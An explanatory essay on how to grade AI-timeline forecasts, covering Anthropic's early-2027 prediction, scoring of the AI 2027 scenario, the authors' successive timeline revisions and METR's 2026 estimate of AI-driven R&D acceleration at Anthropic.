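Replacing "China steals a model" with "the US government publicly accuses China of stealing a model" changes the claim. If China steals a model and the US government keeps quiet, the second claim is false, so the writer has to give a probability for the accusation rather than the theft.

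Dates need a score that gives credit for being close. One solution is to split a date forecast into several yes-or-no questions and average the Brier scores. Here are two invented forecasters of the automated coder, with lower scores being better:

| Forecaster | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2029 | Score if it arrives in 2028 | Score if it arrives after 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
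| Early | 50% | 80% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| Late | 20% | 35% | 50% | 0.24 | 0.14 |

Anyone grading a scenario should also score a simple rule, such as "last year's trend continues", on the same questions and see whether the scenario did better. A writer who gets 40 claims out of 50 right may only have predicted that AI companies would raise more money and release better models, which the simple rule would also have predicted.

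### Anthropic's prediction for early 2027

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which Ryan Greenblatt wrote in late 2025, shows how much work it takes to make such a prediction gradable.

Anthropic had described powerful AI as smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, able to work alone for weeks, and running in millions of copies. Greenblatt turned this into three abilities. The AI would be able to fully or almost fully automate AI research, do nearly all the remote scientific work of most individual companies or labs, and do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. He interpreted "early 2027" generously and set the deadline at the start of July. If AI obviously has none of these abilities by then,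 the prediction has clearly failed. Staff at AI companies should find the first ability fairly easy to judge, but outsiders may have to wait if a company keeps its best models private.

The probability was unclear too. Anthropic's blog post said "we expect", its formal submission said powerful AI could emerge "as soon as" late 2026 or 2027, and chief executive Dario Amodei's essay said only that it could come as early as 2026. Greenblatt assumed Anthropic meant about 50%.

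The prediction can't be checked until July 2027, and Anthropic had published few earlier ones to judge it by. Amodei had said that AI would write 90% of code by about September 2025. Greenblatt thought this hadn't come true, but he considered the share of code written by AI a poor measure. Anthropic's staff reported working only 20% to 40% faster with AI, even though it was probably writing most of the code they committed.

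He therefore wrote the missing milestones himself. He took the timeline of *AI 2027*, judged that the world in October 2025 had reached its June 2025, and squeezed the remaining 27 months into 17 so that powerful AI would arrive in March 2027:

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can usually do alone |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 | Tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 | Tasks that take two weeks |
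| September 2026 | 5 | Tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | | Virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | | Virtually all AI research |

Greenblatt put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. His main reason was that METR's trend pointed to 16-hour tasks at the end of 2026, which is far from full automation. He thought the prediction would probably come true only with a breakthrough of a kind that happens about once a decade. He expected December 2026 to look like March 2026 in the table.

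He also wrote that he would raise his 6% estimate to perhaps 15% if the June 2026 milestones came true. Those numbers limit how far a miss could lower his estimate. If he gave the milestones a 10% chance, for example, a miss would lower it only to 5%, because 0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 5% = 6%. Someone who starts at 50%, and thinks the milestones are 80% likely if powerful AI is coming on time and 10% likely if it isn't, should drop to 18% after a miss. Intermediate milestones therefore test the bold forecast much better than the cautious one.

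By late November 2026 the prediction was still open, and different measures gave different answers. Greenblatt estimated the length of task AI can do inside a company as half of METR's time horizon. Halving the reported horizon of a 40-hour working week gives 20 hours, the level in his table for around mid-April 2026. By this measure, AI progress was about seven months behind Anthropic's prediction but well ahead of Greenblatt's own expectation of roughly day-long tasks.

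Self-reports give the opposite result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Taken literally, this far exceeds the fivefold speed-up in the September row. But METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people judge such questions badly. wunan's forum thread contains the same complaint about an earlier survey. Because Greenblatt named task length as a measure in 2025, neither side can now choose whichever number it prefers.

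If powerful AI hasn't arrived by July 2027, the 6% forecast will score 0.004 and a 50% forecast 0.25. If it has, they will score 0.88 and 0.25. The 6% forecast is better on average if the true chance is below 28%, the midpoint of the two forecasts, but one outcome isn't enough to determine the true chance.

### How the two scenarios have done

*What 2026 Looks Like* is hard to score because Kokotajlo wrote it as a narrative, without giving each event a probability. People usually praise it for anticipating chip controls and models that reason in written steps, but they chose those examples after they knew the outcome. A full grading has to include the misses, some of which were events that happened earlier than the story predicted. For example, the story has AI matching expert players of Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation, in 2025, but Meta announced a program that ranked in the top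 tenth of players in an online league in November 2022. The story also divides the internet into territories with their own censorship and propaganda, and graders could disagree about whether that came true.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) gave each of the scenario's quantitative predictions for 2025 a pace. A pace of 1 means that progress matched the scenario, and 0.5 means that it went half as fast.

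In August 2025, a commenter outside the team graded *AI 2027* in roughly this way. Writing in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread by tdo (2025), the commenter checked the scenario against SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. The best score was about 64% when the scenario came out, and the scenario had it reaching 85% by the end of August. It actually reached 75%, a gain of 11 points instead of 21, or 52% of the predicted pace.

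Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's, with different ways of averaging across categories of prediction giving 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered this a worse indicator. The estimate therefore depends more on the choice of average than the 58% to 66% range suggests.

The clearest misses were benchmark scores. Besides missing on SWE-bench, the scenario predicted that agents would reach 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, in mid-2025, but they didn't pass that score until autumn. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. These are easier to get right, since a prediction like "AI agents go on sale but are unreliable" would have come true in most of the ways 2025 could have gone.

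The grade then rose to 75% in a preliminary analysis in July 2026, and in August Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70% to 90%. The time horizon forecast was one part that came to look more accurate. The scenario's accelerating curve showed four hours at the end of 2025, and another commenter in the 2025 thread had called GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes strong evidence against it. On the chart that Naam reproduces, Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, so the curve was off by a few months, much less than it had seemed in August 2025.

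### From a pace to a date

Dividing the scenario's waiting times by the pace gives a new date. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and depicts the progress from automated coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027, so that period starts 21 months after publication and ends after 33. At 65%, the 21 months become 32 and the 33 become 51, which reproduces the range that Lifland and Kokotajlo give, late 2027 to mid-2029. Other paces give these dates:

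| Pace | The period starts | The period ends |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

The conversion assumes that the pace stays constant, which is unlikely. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would make the dates later. They also measured the pace while people were still doing most AI research, whereas the scenario's events in 2027 depend on AI doing it. The pace will rise if AI helps more than the scenario supposes and fall if it helps less. Nine months of benchmark scores provide almost no evidence about which will happen.

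The conversion also assumes that progress on the graded measures leads to the milestone. A model can score below the prediction on SWE-bench and still become very useful to researchers, or reach the predicted score and remain useless for choosing experiments.

### Who does the grading

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario and decided which predictions to count and how to combine them. They don't appear to have graded generously, since they preferred the average that made them look worse. But an author knows what a vague sentence was supposed to mean and may give it credit that a stranger wouldn't.

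Outside assessments were harsher. In October 2025, six months after publication, Greenblatt judged that the world was about four months behind the scenario. If the two started level, the world had moved at about a third of the scenario's pace. He also thought AI was speeding up AI research by a factor of about 1.1 or less, compared with about 1.25 in *AI 2027*. These were rough impressions, and he had discussed his article with Kokotajlo and Lifland, so his assessment isn't entirely independent.

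Naam is more critical. Using data on work inside OpenAI and Google, he calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He concludes that the original *AI 2027* curve overestimates real task lengths more than a hundredfold. But the curve was a forecast of METR-style test results, and Naam acknowledges that its authors expected a gap between tests and real work. His result is a good reason to doubt that the curve measures what matters, but it would be unfair to mark a forecast of test results wrong because it doesn't match real work.

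The authors would do better to list the scenario's claims before publication and pay two outsiders to grade them, including one who expects the scenario to fail.

### The revisions up to August 2026

While others were grading the scenario, its authors kept changing their forecasts. The table gives the medians. The April 2025 coding forecast is for the superhuman coder, and the later ones are for the automated coder. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

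| Forecast made in | Coding, Kokotajlo | Coding, Lifland | AGI, Kokotajlo | AGI, Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | 2030 | 2028 | 2031 |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | – | – |

The 2025 delays had different causes. In August 2025, after a conversation with Greenblatt, Kokotajlo moved his AGI forecast to the end of 2029, mainly in response to evidence. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) explains that very fast progress might have produced an eight-hour time horizon by then. GPT-5's was a little over two hours, and although horizons were doubling faster than before, there had been no big jump.

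Lifland's reasons were more mixed. AI Futures Project records that he moved his AGI forecast from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the timelines model and partly because METR found that AI had slowed some developers down. In November he moved it to 2035 because of early results from the group's new model, which used a different method of calculation and was released in December.

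The April 2026 revision relied more on evidence, apart from Kokotajlo's lower requirement for an automated coder. Kokotajlo and colleagues cited METR's new measurements and strong sales of coding agents. They also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept insisting, publicly and privately, that automated research was coming soon.

The main change in August was again to the method, which now used coding uplift and revenue as well as the time horizon. The authors described their timelines as slightly shorter. They also stated that the forecasts left out any deliberate slowdown, so a reader who had taken the earlier dates as unconditional was comparing two different kinds of forecast.

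Forecasters can separate these causes by running the old model on the new data before switching models. In an invented example, the old model gives a date for AGI of 2031 on the old data and 2030 on the new data, and a new model gives 2033 on the new data. The new data moved the forecast one year earlier and the new model moved it three years later, but a headline would report only the net delay of two years.

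### The November 2026 revision

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In a passage quoted by thezvi, METR says it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

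Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders can check only part of the case:

- **Test scores.** Anthropic's index of benchmark results had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of doing the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and including other companies' models gave 1.4.
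- **Computing power.** METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change.
- **The role of AI.** METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.
- **Bottlenecks.** METR saw no sign of a serious one in the next 12 months, but its view had changed several times as it learned more.

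Anthropic largely agreed. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. METR found it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic said in the latest filing for its stock-market listing that it has now crossed its line of two years' progress in one.

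Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, drew the consequences for their forecasts. They calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate, a level that *AI 2027* reaches five months later. Raising METR's overall figure to the power of 0.8, AI's share of the acceleration, gives about the same answer: 2^0.8 = 1.74. The result depends heavily on METR's estimate:

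| Overall acceleration | Part due to AI |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 2.4 |

Less than three months earlier, the probability of an acceleration of 1.7 or more in November 2026 had been under 4% even in Kokotajlo's model-based distribution, the most aggressive of the authors' distributions. Now all the authors thought that the superhuman AI researcher, AI good enough for a company to do without its human researchers, would probably arrive during 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that it would arrive by the end of 2028. The authors also now gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI matching top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

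They used several methods to forecast the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Arrival |
|---|---|
| The existing model, keeping only the simulated futures that match an acceleration of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste, the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments, continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates keeps rising | Late 2027 |
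| Each gain in general ability keeps adding more to research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Staff's self-reported productivity keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The five methods draw heavily on the same recent data from one company, so they are not separate confirmations. The first is also the most fragile. Fewer than 4% of the simulated futures in Kokotajlo's version were that fast, so the new date came from the few runs with unusual settings. When the authors also required a slower acceleration of 1.2 in May, the predicted arrival moved later. They explored why the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion, and they warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors.

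METR's figure is uncertain, and a forecaster who fully trusted the August model should have discounted it. Suppose METR would report a doubling half the time if AI's true contribution was at least 1.7, and a tenth of the time otherwise. The report would then raise the model's 4% chance of a contribution that large to only 17%. Treating 1.7 as roughly right therefore required trusting METR's investigation more than the model. That is reasonable, since the 4% came from inside the model and made little allowance for the model being wrong.

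The 2027 forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, although the authors call for one in the same post. If companies or governments pause development and what the forecast predicts doesn't arrive in 2027, it can't be graded as right or wrong. The authors should define "substantial" now to avoid an argument later. A two-week pause at one company presumably doesn't count, but a six-month pause at two of the three leading companies might.

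### Criticism since November

Rodriguez considers Toby Ord's objection the strongest. Ord pointed out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump. After allowing for that jump, the test scores show progress only 1.4 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of that speed-up, AI alone would have made progress about 1.3 times as fast, and most of the surprise would disappear. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were only the part of the evidence METR could publish. He may be right, but readers would have to trust METR on the point in dispute.

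Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. But Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli, who tested METR's result on public data, had expected to cast doubt on it and ended up convinced.

thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. He also made nearly the opposite complaint, that forecasters should have moved months earlier because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration all along. Greenblatt accepted part of the blame. He had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026 and said he had been seriously wrong.

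### Sound updating or uninformative dates

Between April 2025 and April 2026, Lifland's AGI median went from 2031 to 2035 and then back to about 2033. Seven months later, he and his co-authors thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. One interpretation is that the forecasters did what they should, because they published their reasons, moved in both directions, and said when they had been wrong. The other is that a date that can move by several years in a few months never contained much information.

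The intervals support the more charitable interpretation, because a wide interval should allow the median to move a long way. In April 2025 Lifland gave an 80% range of 2026 to after 2050 for the superhuman coder, and every median since then for a coding milestone falls inside it.

The medians support the harsher one. Much of their movement in 2025 came from corrected errors and a new model rather than from changes in the world. Anyone who planned around the difference between 2031 and 2033 was mostly responding to changes in Lifland's software. The under-4% surprise is more worrying because the forecast was for only three months ahead, where a forecaster should do best. A calibrated forecaster will be surprised this way about once in every 25 such forecasts, so a single case proves little, but Greenblatt's similar miss suggests that informed people shared a mistake.

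On balance, the forecasts were informative about whether very capable AI could come within a few years, and much less so about which year.

### What a calibrated forecaster's revisions look like

A good forecaster shouldn't expect their next revision to raise or lower a probability on average. Someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 30% chance, and expects to say 40% next month, should say 40% now. This rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, not to a median date, which can drift later simply because time passes and the event hasn't happened.

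A calibrated forecaster can expect moves in one direction to be more common than moves in the other. Greenblatt expected that 2026 would most likely make his timelines a little longer, balanced by a smaller chance that it would make them much shorter. For example, a forecaster at 20% might expect an 80% chance of falling to 15% and a 20% chance of rising to 40%, which averages out at 20%. Forecasts that move slightly later several times and then suddenly earlier, roughly as happened between 2025 and November 2026, can therefore be perfectly calibrated.

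A long run of revisions towards earlier dates is harder to excuse. The AI Futures Project recorded Lifland's median date for AGI as 2060 in 2021, then 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. If each revision were equally likely to be earlier or later, five in a row towards earlier dates would happen about 3% of the time. He probably reacted too slowly at each step, and thezvi made the same complaint about forecasters in 2026.

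A grader can also test the size of a forecaster's revisions. Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed in a 2021 paper that, for a calibrated forecaster, the squared changes in a probability should on average add up to the fall in uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p). Kokotajlo's probability of AGI by the end of 2027 was about 20% in January 2026. If it was 40% in April 2025, when his median was 2028, and 50% in November 2026, the middle of his group's range, then the squared changes add up to 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13, while uncertainty rose from 0.24 to 0.25. This hints that he overreacted in one direction or the other, though the rule holds only on average, the 40% and 50% figures are guesses, and the November range assumes no slowdown.

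More questions would make the test more informative. Each quarter, the group could publish its probability of reaching each milestone by the same three dates, using the same definitions, and report how much new data and new methods had each changed that probability. It could also write down now what pace of progress in May 2027 would lead it to raise or lower those probabilities, and by how much, as Greenblatt did for June 2026.
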